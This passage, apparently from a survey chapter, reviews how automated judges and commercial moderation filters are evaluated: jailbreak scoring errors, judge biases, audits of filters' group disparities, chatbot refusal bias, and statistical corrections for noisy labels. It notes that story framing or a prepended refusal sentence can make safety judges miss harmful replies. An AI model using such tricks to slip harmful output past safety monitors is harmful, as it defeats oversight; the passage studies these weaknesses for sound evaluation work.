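Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, did a much larger check. They took 100 requests from HarmBench, collected replies from four open-weight chatbots under five attack methods, and had people rate the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but the two parts add up to the larger figure.)

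The paper compares human labels with the verdicts of four judges, all built for safety work. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges' average accuracy was little better than chance; the paper reports it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

The judges' accuracy depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. When the attack sent the request unchanged, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of the larger Gemma 27B's. In general, smaller chatbots' replies were slightly harder to judge. Accuracy also varied between individual requests and between categories of harm, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation.

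A badly placed cut-off does not explain the result. Schwinn and colleagues calculated how often one judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one, a measure that does not depend on the cut-off. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate ranged from 48% to 64% across attacks, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers tested the judges on harder replies than a typical jailbreak test produces, so these figures do not mean that judges are usually no better than chance. Before people labelled the replies, the researchers ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, over all of them and kept only those it marked as harmful. Most replies in a jailbreak test are plain refusals, and paying people to confirm them would have used up the budget. But plain refusals are also the easiest replies to judge. The replies that remained had all looked harmful to one judge, so other judges could be expected to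 make more mistakes on them. The HarmBench classifier's 90% accuracy in Gao's test is therefore compatible with its poor results here.

The filtering also makes it impossible to estimate how much harm the judges miss in ordinary use, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed. The data can show how often the other four judges miss harm in replies that StrongREJECT flagged, but the harm in those replies may be more obvious.

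Of the 6,642 replies in this sample, all flagged by StrongREJECT, people rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless. (The paper swaps these two percentages.) Nearly four in five of the flags, at least in this sample, were therefore false alarms. The raters counted a reply as harmful if the chatbot was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so their definition of harm was not especially strict.

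That 22% depends partly on the mix of attacks, because some methods make far more attempts than others. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies to a request. With a false positive rate of *f* on each reply and *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm on a request that the chatbot always refuses is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If the judge's false positive rate *f* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 63% after 1,000 attempts and practically 100% after 10,000, the most that one method in the study made per request. A judge with an apparently excellent error rate can therefore score a chatbot as failing on every request even if it never complied.

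Schwinn and colleagues corrected the reported success rates by multiplying them by precision, as Gao does, which lowered the rates considerably for several attacks. In one comparison, the method that makes the most attempts had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. They suggest collecting several flagged replies to a request before concluding that the chatbot has complied. This should help unless the same feature causes all of a judge's false alarms on that request.

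They also propose testing chatbots on requests whose replies are easier to judge. On the best 41 of the 100 requests, the judges' average accuracy was 70%. Part of that improvement is probably luck, since the researchers picked those 41 by the judges' accuracy on the same labels. Such a benchmark would also leave out kinds of harm that are hard to recognise, which could be the ones a company most needs to know about.

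### Changes in style

Chatbots differ in both their writing style and what they are willing to write. To separate the two, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in different styles while keeping their content. People who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so any change in a judge's verdicts came from the style.

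Turning the replies into stories had the largest effect. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the original replies and the second is for the stories. The last column shows the result of the attack success formula with α set to 50%.

| Judge | False negative rate | False positive rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 36% | 22% / 14% | 55% / 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 70% | 10% / 4% | 30% / 17% |
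| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% / 2% | 12% / 18% | 54% / 58% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 12% / 6% | 55% / 47% |

If two chatbots gave the same content, one plainly and the other as stories, the HarmBench classifier would rate the second 16 points safer, while LLaMA Guard would rate it 4 points less safe. WildGuard was almost as accurate on the stories (91%) as on the originals (93%), but the rate of harmful responses it reported fell by 8 points because it missed more harmful responses and raised fewer false alarms.

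With only 50 replies of each kind, one reply moves an error rate by two percentage points, and LLaMA Guard's shift comes from about four replies. The drop for the HarmBench classifier is harder to attribute to chance. Formatting the replies as bullet points had little effect on most judges.

Judges may also confuse apologies with safety. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of a refusal. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 to choose the safer of two replies or call a tie. When the replies were identical except that one began with an apology, the most affected judge preferred the apologetic reply by a margin of about 98%.

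That figure, which other researchers often repeat, comes from an artificial situation in which the judge had nothing else to go on. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared replies from two different chatbots and added apologies to one chatbot's replies. The apologies changed that chatbot's win rate by at most 15 points. Swapping the order in which the judge saw the replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Either effect could reverse a close comparison. One judge, Command R, penalised apologies instead of rewarding them, so a chatbot that apologises a lot might do well with one judge and badly with another.

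Checking an automated judge against human labels may not reveal that it relies on superficial features, such as apologies. If 80% of the safe replies in the labelled set contain an apology, a judge that looks only for apologies will agree with people most of the time. It will misjudge a chatbot that refuses without apologising, or that apologises and then complies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily those least affected by such features.

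Gao found a similar weakness in three chat models given grading instructions. Adding a sentence of refusal before a harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, though the figures for two of the models are based on fewer than 50 replies. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in only 0.4% of cases. Two people checked 80 of the replies on which a judge had changed its verdict, and all 80 were still harmful. On two of the 80, the added refusal also misled one of the people.

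### Dialects, kinds of harm and types of test

Judges can also treat dialects differently. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, converted English sentences with human toxicity ratings into 60 varieties of 10 languages and language groups, mostly with translation software and tools that imitate dialects. They asked three fairly small language models to rate the results and calculated each model's dialectal consistency:

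consistency = 1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|.

Consistency averaged 96%, while the models agreed with the human ratings only 49% of the time. (The ratings had several levels, so 49% is better than it would be for a yes-or-no question.) The high consistency is less reassuring than it sounds, because a judge can be equally accurate on two dialects even if its errors are mostly misses in one and mostly false alarms in the other. The judge in the two-chatbot example would be 100% consistent.

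Agreement with people is also hard to interpret here. People rated the original English sentences, so a judge that correctly rated a new version could be marked wrong if the software had changed the sentence's meaning. A speaker from Dhaka, rather than software, rephrased one set of Bengali sentences aloud, but a single speaker can't represent a dialect.

Judges disagree much more about some kinds of harm than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same replies to two sets of requests. One set asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other set was about overtly dangerous subjects such as violence and crime. The table shows how often the judges agreed on whether an English reply was safe, before and after correcting for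 chance agreement.

| Requests | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| Violence, crime and similar subjects | 92% | 0.60 |

Agreement of 74% can be meaningless. Most of the judges called nearly every reply in the first set safe, and judges that do this will agree most of the time regardless of what the replies contain. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it.

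That can hardly be called a label error, because the instructions did not specify whether financial advice from a chatbot is unsafe in itself. If a company compared chatbots on regulated advice, its results would depend largely on whether its judge classified such advice as unsafe.

How often scorers disagree also depends on the type of test. Garak is a free program that runs many kinds of attack on a chatbot and scores the replies, mostly with fixed rules such as searching for certain phrases. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 of Garak's tests on three chatbots and had a language model, Grok 4.1, score the same replies, about 23,000 in all. The two scores differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 tests, on more than half in six, and on only about 1% in the test with the least disagreement.

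The researchers used a third scorer, GPT-5.2, to settle the 22 disputed tests. Grok matched its verdicts 89% of the time, and Garak's own rules matched them 72% of the time. The rules did better than Grok in four of the tests, so replacing them everywhere would make some results worse. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 replies, which is good support for using it. But the 89% measures agreement between two language models, and it would be too high if both made the same mistakes.

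### Judges that make the same mistakes

Evaluators often guard against a bad judge by taking a majority vote among several. As with human raters, this removes only the errors that the judges do not share. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same errors.

Safety judges seem to share many errors. Schwinn and colleagues found several requests on which their four judges agreed with each other almost unanimously but consistently disagreed with the human labels. They also tested each judge on the replies that the other three had all got wrong. Judges that were 51% to 59% accurate overall were right about only 17% to 30% of these replies.

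Part of that drop could occur without any deeper similarity between the judges. If all four flag most replies, the replies that three of them get wrong will mainly be harmless, and the fourth will probably flag those too. But flagging too much is itself a shared error. When the researchers averaged the judges' scores for Llama 3.1 8B, the averages still had no clear relationship with the human ratings.

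Panels of judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study agreed with people more than single judges did and were less swayed by superficial features, although even the best panels remained somewhat sensitive to them. In the study by Erez and colleagues, a vote among three language models matched GPT-5.2's verdicts 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone did. A panel seems to help when its members have different weaknesses. Testers can't tell whether this is the case from how often the members agree, so they need at least some human labels.

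A company that trained its safety filter on one automated judge's labels might test it against a judge from a different developer, to avoid scoring it against labels with the same errors as its training data. The two judges may still make some of the same errors, since they may have been trained on similar data.

### Repeatable verdicts and newer judges

An automated judge can repeat the same bias on every run, so stable verdicts, which testers sometimes take as a sign of quality, are not enough. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models on general benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet it chose answers in one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen them 50% of the time.

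This study is the most up-to-date of these, with judges released as recently as March 2026, but it did not test judgments of harm. Its results suggest that better models make better judges on some questions but not on others. The table shows three models' chance-corrected agreement with the reference answers on two of the benchmarks.

| Judge | Released | Objectively correct answers (JudgeBench) | Human preferences (MT-Bench) |
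|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The newer models are much better at recognising a correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people will prefer. Norman and colleagues think the preference benchmark hides real differences between strong judges. Alternatively, people's preferences may vary too much for any judge to match closely. Harm labels probably fall somewhere between correctness and preference, because some are largely factual, such as whether a reply contains working instructions for a crime, and others are not, such as whether a joke is offensive.

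Some biases have become smaller. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no preference for either answer position, though GPT-5.4 still favoured one by about 8 percentage points. None of the 21 judges had more than a very slight preference for longer answers.

None of these studies compares the leading commercial models of late 2026 with human harm labels. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (October 2026) counts judges' false positives and false negatives separately against human labels, but its language-model judges come from the open Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families. The best current judges may well make fewer errors than the older studies found. Testers who use one of them still need to measure its errors on each chatbot's replies, since even a very accurate judge can favour one chatbot over another.

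## Audits of deployed moderation filters and chatbots

Companies that sell moderation filters publish little about how the filters treat different groups. Outside researchers try to find out by sending the filters thousands of texts and recording the results. Some audits compare the results with the labels in a public dataset, so they inherit any bias in those labels. Others compare only how often a system flags or refuses texts about different groups, which doesn't require harm labels but depends on other assumptions.

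### Error rates for five commercial filters

A website without its own filter can send each comment to an outside service, which returns scores for hate speech and related categories. The workshop paper *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) audited four of these services. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) added a fifth and ran about five million queries.

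The larger audit took its labels from four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen contain more implicit hate, such as insulting generalisations without slurs. A language model wrote many of ToxiGen's texts. Each pair in the table gives the observed false positive rate, then the observed false negative rate.

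| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 3% / 56% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

(For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the 2025 paper prints 5.6% and 33.2%, and the workshop paper 33.2% and 56.0%. Neither pair fits the accuracy of 70.3% that both papers report. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% do, so a misplaced decimal point is the likely cause.)

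The same filter can look strict on one dataset and lax on another. Some of this variation comes from the texts, since every service missed more hate in the two datasets of implicit hate speech. But the datasets and services also define hate speech differently, so the researchers had to choose which of each service's scores best matched each dataset's definition. A filter that correctly flags a vulgar insult under its own criterion may still be marked wrong because the dataset's definition excludes such insults.

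Hartmann and colleagues also compared how the filters handled texts about eight groups. The filters tended to flag harmless texts about black and LGBTQIA+ people, and most of them often missed hate aimed at disabled people. The researchers point out that such comparisons assume the labels are valid and the texts about each group are equally difficult to classify.

Some of the results are too extreme for label errors to explain. ToxiGen had 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 labelled toxic and 200 labelled harmless, and Google's service flagged 385 of them. Even if the 15 it let through were all harmless, its true false positive rate could be below 50% only if fewer than 30 of the 400 texts were harmless. At least 171 of the 200 "harmless" labels would then have to be wrong.

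Measurements of smaller gaps between groups are much less reliable, because biased labels could exaggerate or hide these gaps, depending on whether the filter shares the annotators' misreadings.

To get better labels, Hartmann and colleagues used only texts on which at least three annotators agreed, though they say this does not fully solve the problem. Misreadings that the annotators share would remain. Requiring agreement also removes difficult texts, so the filters may make more mistakes in ordinary use than in the audit.

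Two of the researchers then reread 2,014 of the filters' apparent errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen. They agreed with the filter rather than the label on 13% of Perspective's apparent false positives and 10% of OpenAI's, but on 2% or 3% for the other three services. Label errors therefore seem to inflate some filters' false positive counts more than others'. The researchers were unsure about another 9% to 17% of the apparent false positives. Even if all of those were label errors, at least three-quarters of each filter's apparent false positives would still be real errors.

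The researchers reread only the texts on which the filter and its labels disagreed, so this check could not find mistakes that the two shared.

On Civil Comments, the filters may share the mistakes in the test labels. Jigsaw, the Google sister company that developed Perspective, also published that dataset. Perspective scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one 97% of the time on Civil Comments, compared with 70% to 83% on the other three datasets. Amazon's service also scored 97% on Civil Comments, and 73% to 79% on the others. The workshop paper suggests that Amazon probably trained its service on the same data. Longer texts may explain part of the difference. But if the same annotators produced the training and test labels, the low error rates on Civil Comments are weak evidence that either filter is accurate.

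### Twitch's chat filter

Twitch, a live-streaming site, offers streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds back abusive chat messages. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues set up private streams, turned AutoMod's discrimination filters to their strictest setting and sent it more than 107,000 comments from four labelled datasets. AutoMod caught 22% of the comments labelled hateful and blocked 16% of those labelled harmless.

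Label errors are unlikely to explain AutoMod's low detection rate on SBIC. Each post in SBIC has an offensiveness score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a post as hateful only if it scored 1, meaning that the annotators were unanimous. AutoMod caught just 19% of these posts, and an even smaller share when the researchers lowered the threshold.

If the SBIC labels err only by marking harmless posts as hateful, and AutoMod correctly let all of those posts through, 62% of the "hateful" labels would have to be wrong for AutoMod to be catching half of the real hate. A more plausible defense of AutoMod is that the criteria differ. SBIC's annotators judged whether posts were offensive, while Twitch's rule concerns hatred and discrimination, so some of the posts that the audit counts as misses may not have broken the rule.

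The comparisons between kinds of hate are much less certain. The table shows the share of hateful comments that AutoMod caught with only the relevant filter on. DynaHate is a dataset designed to fool hate speech classifiers.

| Subject of the hate | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% |
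| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% |

AutoMod caught hate about disability more often than any other kind in DynaHate and less often than any other kind in ToxiGen, so an auditor with only one of these datasets would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it was. Modest label error could also account for some of the gaps between categories. In SBIC, AutoMod would have caught hate about race and hate about disability equally often if 23% of the "hateful" labels in the race category were wrong and AutoMod had let all of those posts through.

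Shukla and colleagues note that their findings are almost identical to those of Hartmann and colleagues, and say that this supports their approach. The support is weaker than it seems because both audits used SBIC and ToxiGen, so any mistakes in those datasets' labels would affect both.

One of their tests did not depend on annotators, so annotator bias could not have caused its result. Twitch's guidelines allow certain sensitive words in an empowering context if the intent is clear. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, such as educational ones. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these sentences at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one, though GPT-4o may have written a few that were unclear.

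### Comparing flag rates

An auditor can avoid harm labels by comparing only how often a filter flags texts about each group. With *Ŷ* for the filter's decision and *A* for the group, as before, the demographic parity gap is

|Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) − Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1)|.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, calculated this gap for Perspective and for filters from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai. Most of their texts were comments from a Jigsaw dataset that records which groups each comment mentions. OpenAI's filter had the largest gaps overall. Its gap for sexual orientation was 0.132, meaning that it flagged comments about heterosexual people and comments about everyone else at rates 13.2 percentage points apart. Its gaps were 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability.

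These figures don't depend on harm labels, so they cannot show whether the filter was wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments about group A are abusive, as are 200 of 1,000 about group B. A perfect filter flags 10% of the comments about group A and 20% of those about group B, a gap of 0.10. A filter that flags 15% of each has no gap, but it must miss at least 50 abusive comments about group B and wrongly flag at least 50 harmless ones about group A.

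OpenAI's gap on sexual orientation could therefore reflect bias or more abuse in one set of comments. To find out which, an auditor would need to know the base rate of abuse in each set, which again requires harm labels.

The measure also rewards filters whose decisions depend little on what a comment says. Achara and Chhabra used a filter that flags comments at random as their standard of perfect fairness. Google's filter came closest to it, and also flagged far more comments than the others. A filter that flagged everything would have no gap. When the researchers later raised the score needed to flag a comment from 0.5 to 0.7, which should make a filter flag fewer comments, Google's result got worse and Perspective's improved.

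These groups are also defined by whom the comments mention, not by who wrote them. A filter that treats comments about gay people fairly may still be unfair to gay users, who may be more likely to use reclaimed slurs.

### Comparing flag rates within similar content

Conditional statistical parity tries to deal with different base rates by comparing only texts that are alike in some relevant way. If *C* = 1 marks those texts, the gap is

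|Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *C* = 1, *A* = 0) − Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *C* = 1, *A* = 1)|.

Achara and Chhabra compared comments that portray a group negatively. They identified these comments with a BERT-based classifier, which marked 67% of all the comments as negative. OpenAI's filter again had the largest gaps.

The classifier's verdict can introduce the same kind of bias as a biased harm label. Suppose there are 100 negative comments about each group, and the classifier finds them all. It also misclassifies 50 neutral comments about group B as negative, perhaps because it associates the group's name with insults. The table shows two filters that both flag 60% of the truly negative comments about each group.

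| Filter | Flagged, group A | Flagged, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags none of the neutral comments | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 0.20 |
| Flags 30 of the 50 misread neutral comments | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 0 |

The fair filter fails, and the one that partly shares the classifier's bias passes. Similarly, a filter that makes the same mistakes as its raters can pass a test of equal error rates. An auditor who uses this measure should therefore check how often the content classifier is wrong about each group. Even a perfect classifier might not be enough, because negative comments about one group could be more abusive than those about another.

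### Changing only the group

Another way to deal with different base rates is to give the filter the same sentence twice, changing only the group it mentions. For example, an auditor might compare a filter's scores for

- "My neighbour is straight."
- "My neighbour is gay."

Hartmann and colleagues tested 34 pairs of terms in about 35,000 pairs of sentences, some from artificial templates and some from HateXplain. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the hate score for the marginalised group's term from the score for the dominant group's term. The average difference for "gay" was −0.24, which is the difference if the dominant group's sentence scores 0.05 and the marginalised group's scores 0.29. Every filter gave higher hate scores to terms for LGBTQIA+ people than to the dominant group's terms. Terms for Latin American people often scored lower than "white".

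An auditor only has to accept that both sentences should get the same verdict, which is usually easy when they are short and neutral. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether either one is harmful.

This test's results can differ greatly from those of other measures. OpenAI's filter looked the least biased of the five tested, but the least fair of four in Achara and Chhabra's comparison of flag rates. Both results could be right, because a filter may react similarly to the names of different groups yet flag more comments about one group because those comments contain more abuse or other words that trigger it.

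Swapping terms can also miss bias that doesn't come from the terms themselves. Google's filter had very high false positive rates on texts about Muslims, but changing the group name made little difference to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words, such as "Islam", may be the cause. The test would be even less useful for the company with two dialects, whose raters misread whole expressions, because rewriting a greeting from dialect B in dialect A could also change its meaning.

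Small changes in wording can change a comment's meaning. Achara and Chhabra had a language model paraphrase comments, then checked the paraphrases of 300 harmful ones and judged 35 harmless. A filter that changed its verdict on those 35 was right to do so. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had missed and replaced the neutral names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110. This is good evidence that AutoMod relies on slurs, but it does not show unequal treatment, because the new posts were worse.

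### Requests to attack different groups

Researchers have used the same method on chatbots. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 harmful requests, such as requests for stereotypes about a group, and inserted the names of 41 groups into each. They sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and calculated for each group

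refusal rate = refusals / (refusals + partial refusals + compliant replies).

In one example, a chatbot refused to produce stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. Among religious groups, all the chatbots most often refused requests targeting Jewish or Muslim people and least often refused those targeting Taoists. Among nationalities, requests about Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest refusal rates. Most chatbots protected transgender people more than men or women, but GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender.

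Every group appears in the same 800 requests, so differences in what people ask about each group cannot explain the gaps. But the same request can be more dangerous for one group than for another. One template asks for a news report blaming a group for global conflicts. Such a report about Jewish people repeats a conspiracy theory with a long history of violence, while most readers would find one about Taoists absurd. A chatbot that refuses only the first may be responding to a real difference in harm. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how severe the harm to each group was. If chatbots should refuse every request, as they assume, the unequal rates still show that some groups get less protection.

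This audit also relies on labels, but they record whether the chatbot refused rather than whether the text is harmful. A keyword search identified about 72% of the replies as refusals, and each chatbot then classified the rest of its own replies. Two people checked 500 of the results. On a score that combines precision and recall, the automated labels reached 98% for refusals but only 54% for compliant replies and 56% for partial refusals. A common error was labeling compliant replies as partial refusals.

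The differences in refusal rates are therefore more trustworthy than the differences in compliance, such as the finding that, of the five sexual orientations tested, the chatbots complied most often with requests attacking heterosexual people. The check would be more useful if it also gave the accuracy for each targeted group. For example, if the chatbots were more likely to label a disclaimer as a refusal when the request targeted Muslims, Muslims would seem better protected than they are.

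### OpenAI's test of users' names

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* studies whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. It compares replies to the same request from users whose names suggest different genders or races. A language model grades the replies for differences that reflect harmful stereotypes. The study covered six OpenAI models, 66 kinds of task, two genders and four races.

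According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the grader agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, and less often on racial and ethnic stereotypes. The grader also found fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender ones. ChatGPT may produce fewer racial stereotypes, or the grader may miss more of them.

High agreement with human raters would not settle this. Suppose 2% of comparisons of each kind contain a harmful stereotype, and the grader raises no false alarms but detects 90% of the gender stereotypes and only half of the racial ones. The measured rates would be 1.8% for gender and 1% for race, yet the grader would agree with accurate human raters 99.8% of the time on gender and 99% on race. OpenAI would need to know how many stereotypes of each kind the grader misses and how many it wrongly reports.

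Gender and race are also broad categories. The grader might agree with people more often about names associated with one race than another, and a single figure for race would average over the difference. A company may also have to rely on the grader where it has no human ratings, for privacy or other reasons. Only the grader analysed patterns across ChatGPT users' conversations, so its error rates there could differ from those on the replies that people had rated. OpenAI says it needs to define harmful stereotypes better and make the grader more accurate.

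## Correcting results with a small set of trusted labels

An evaluator who suspects that cheap labels are wrong can adjust the results without relabelling every item. A few hundred carefully checked items can show how often the labels are wrong and in which direction, and the evaluator can then use this information to adjust the results for thousands of others. Medical researchers have corrected screening test results this way since the 1970s, and statisticians have recently adapted these methods to automated judges.

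### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct estimates of how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. The correction uses the test's *sensitivity*, the share of sick people it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. For an automated judge, sensitivity is the true positive rate and specificity is one minus the false positive rate.

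In these terms, the earlier formula for the expected attack success rate is

*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ),

where *p* is the share of a chatbot's replies that the judge marks as harmful and θ is the share that really are. Solving it for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge marks 18% of a chatbot's replies as harmful in both English and French. A sample with trusted labels in each language shows that the judge catches the same share of harmful replies in both but wrongly flags more harmless ones in French.

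| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Marked harmful, per 1,000 replies | 180 | 180 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Corrected harm rate | 15.3% | 4.0% |
| Harmful replies caught, per 1,000 | 138 | 36 |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | 42 | 144 |

For French, the calculation is (0.18 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04. The chatbot is almost four times as likely to give a harmful reply in English as in French, even though the uncorrected rate was 18% in both languages.

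The corrected rates are less certain than they look, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval based on the approximate variance

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

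where *n* is the number of replies that only the judge labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies in the trusted sample. Running the judge on more replies shrinks only the first term. With 100 trusted replies of each kind per language and unlimited judge labels, the French rate is 4% plus or minus 9 points. The gap between the languages is 11 points, plus or minus 10.

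Most of the uncertainty about French comes from the judge's specificity, so the evaluator should check more harmless replies. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best split, which works out here to about 170 harmless and 30 harmful replies. Using this split reduces the margin from 9 points to 7 with the same number of labels.

In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 trusted ones, intervals calculated from the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The method's corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' replies, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

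### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's apparent rate and adds the average difference between the trusted label and the judge's label in the trusted sample:

corrected rate = apparent rate + average of (trusted label − judge's label).

Suppose the evaluator checks 200 French replies chosen at random and finds 8 harmful ones. The judge flagged 7 of these and 29 harmless replies, so its count was 28 too high, which raised its rate by 14 percentage points. Subtracting 14 points from the judge's rate of 18% gives a corrected rate of 4%.

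Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, unless the judge is perfect, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the trusted sample is a random part of the data under evaluation and both sets are large.

A tuned version called PPI++ does better still by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

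corrected rate = average trusted label + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the trusted sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on both kinds of item, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

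Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when harm is more or less common in the trusted sample than in the data under evaluation. Evaluators often create this difference deliberately, because a random sample may contain very few harmful replies. If the French trusted sample had 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, the judge would miss 10 and wrongly flag 15. It would overcount harmful replies by 5 out of 200, or 2.5 percentage points, so prediction-powered inference would lower the rate only from 18% to 15.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 4%, because all it needs from the trusted sample is the judge's error rate on each kind of reply. An evaluator could still use prediction-powered inference by weighting the trusted replies, if the right weights are known from the sampling design.

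### Correcting a filter's error rates

The corrections so far estimate how often a chatbot produces harm. To correct a filter's false positive rate, an evaluator needs to know how many harmless messages the filter flagged and how many it let through. A tempting shortcut is to measure the raters' error rates once per dialect and apply them to both flagged and unflagged messages.

This shortcut would have misled the company in the first two-dialect example. Its raters recognised all 100 harmful messages in dialect B and misread 100 of the 900 harmless ones, so their sensitivity was 100% and their specificity 88.9%. They marked 160 of the 240 flagged messages as harmful, which the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects to 150. That leaves 90 flagged messages that were harmless, for a false positive rate of 10%, the same misleading figure the company started with. The filter had actually flagged 160 of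 the 900 harmless messages, or 17.8%.

The correction fails because the filter and the raters make many of the same mistakes. The raters misread half of the harmless messages that the filter flagged but fewer than 3% of the harmless messages it let through, so their average error rate is wrong for both groups. An evaluator might notice the problem here, because the calculation gives 150 harmful messages among those flagged when only 100 messages in the dialect are harmful. If the filter and the raters shared fewer mistakes, the result could still be wrong but look plausible.

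Evaluators can correct for these shared mistakes by measuring the raters' errors separately for flagged and unflagged messages. Prediction-powered inference also works if the evaluator applies it directly to the number of harmless messages flagged, because a random trusted sample will contain the shared mistakes in their true proportions.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a related method for comparing error rates between groups. For each group, they use the labelled cases to fit a model that predicts the true outcome from the system's score and any other recorded information. They then use the model to predict outcomes for the unlabelled cases, and calculate the error rates from those predictions. The estimates converge on the true error rates even if the model fits the data poorly, provided its inputs include the system's score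 and final decision.

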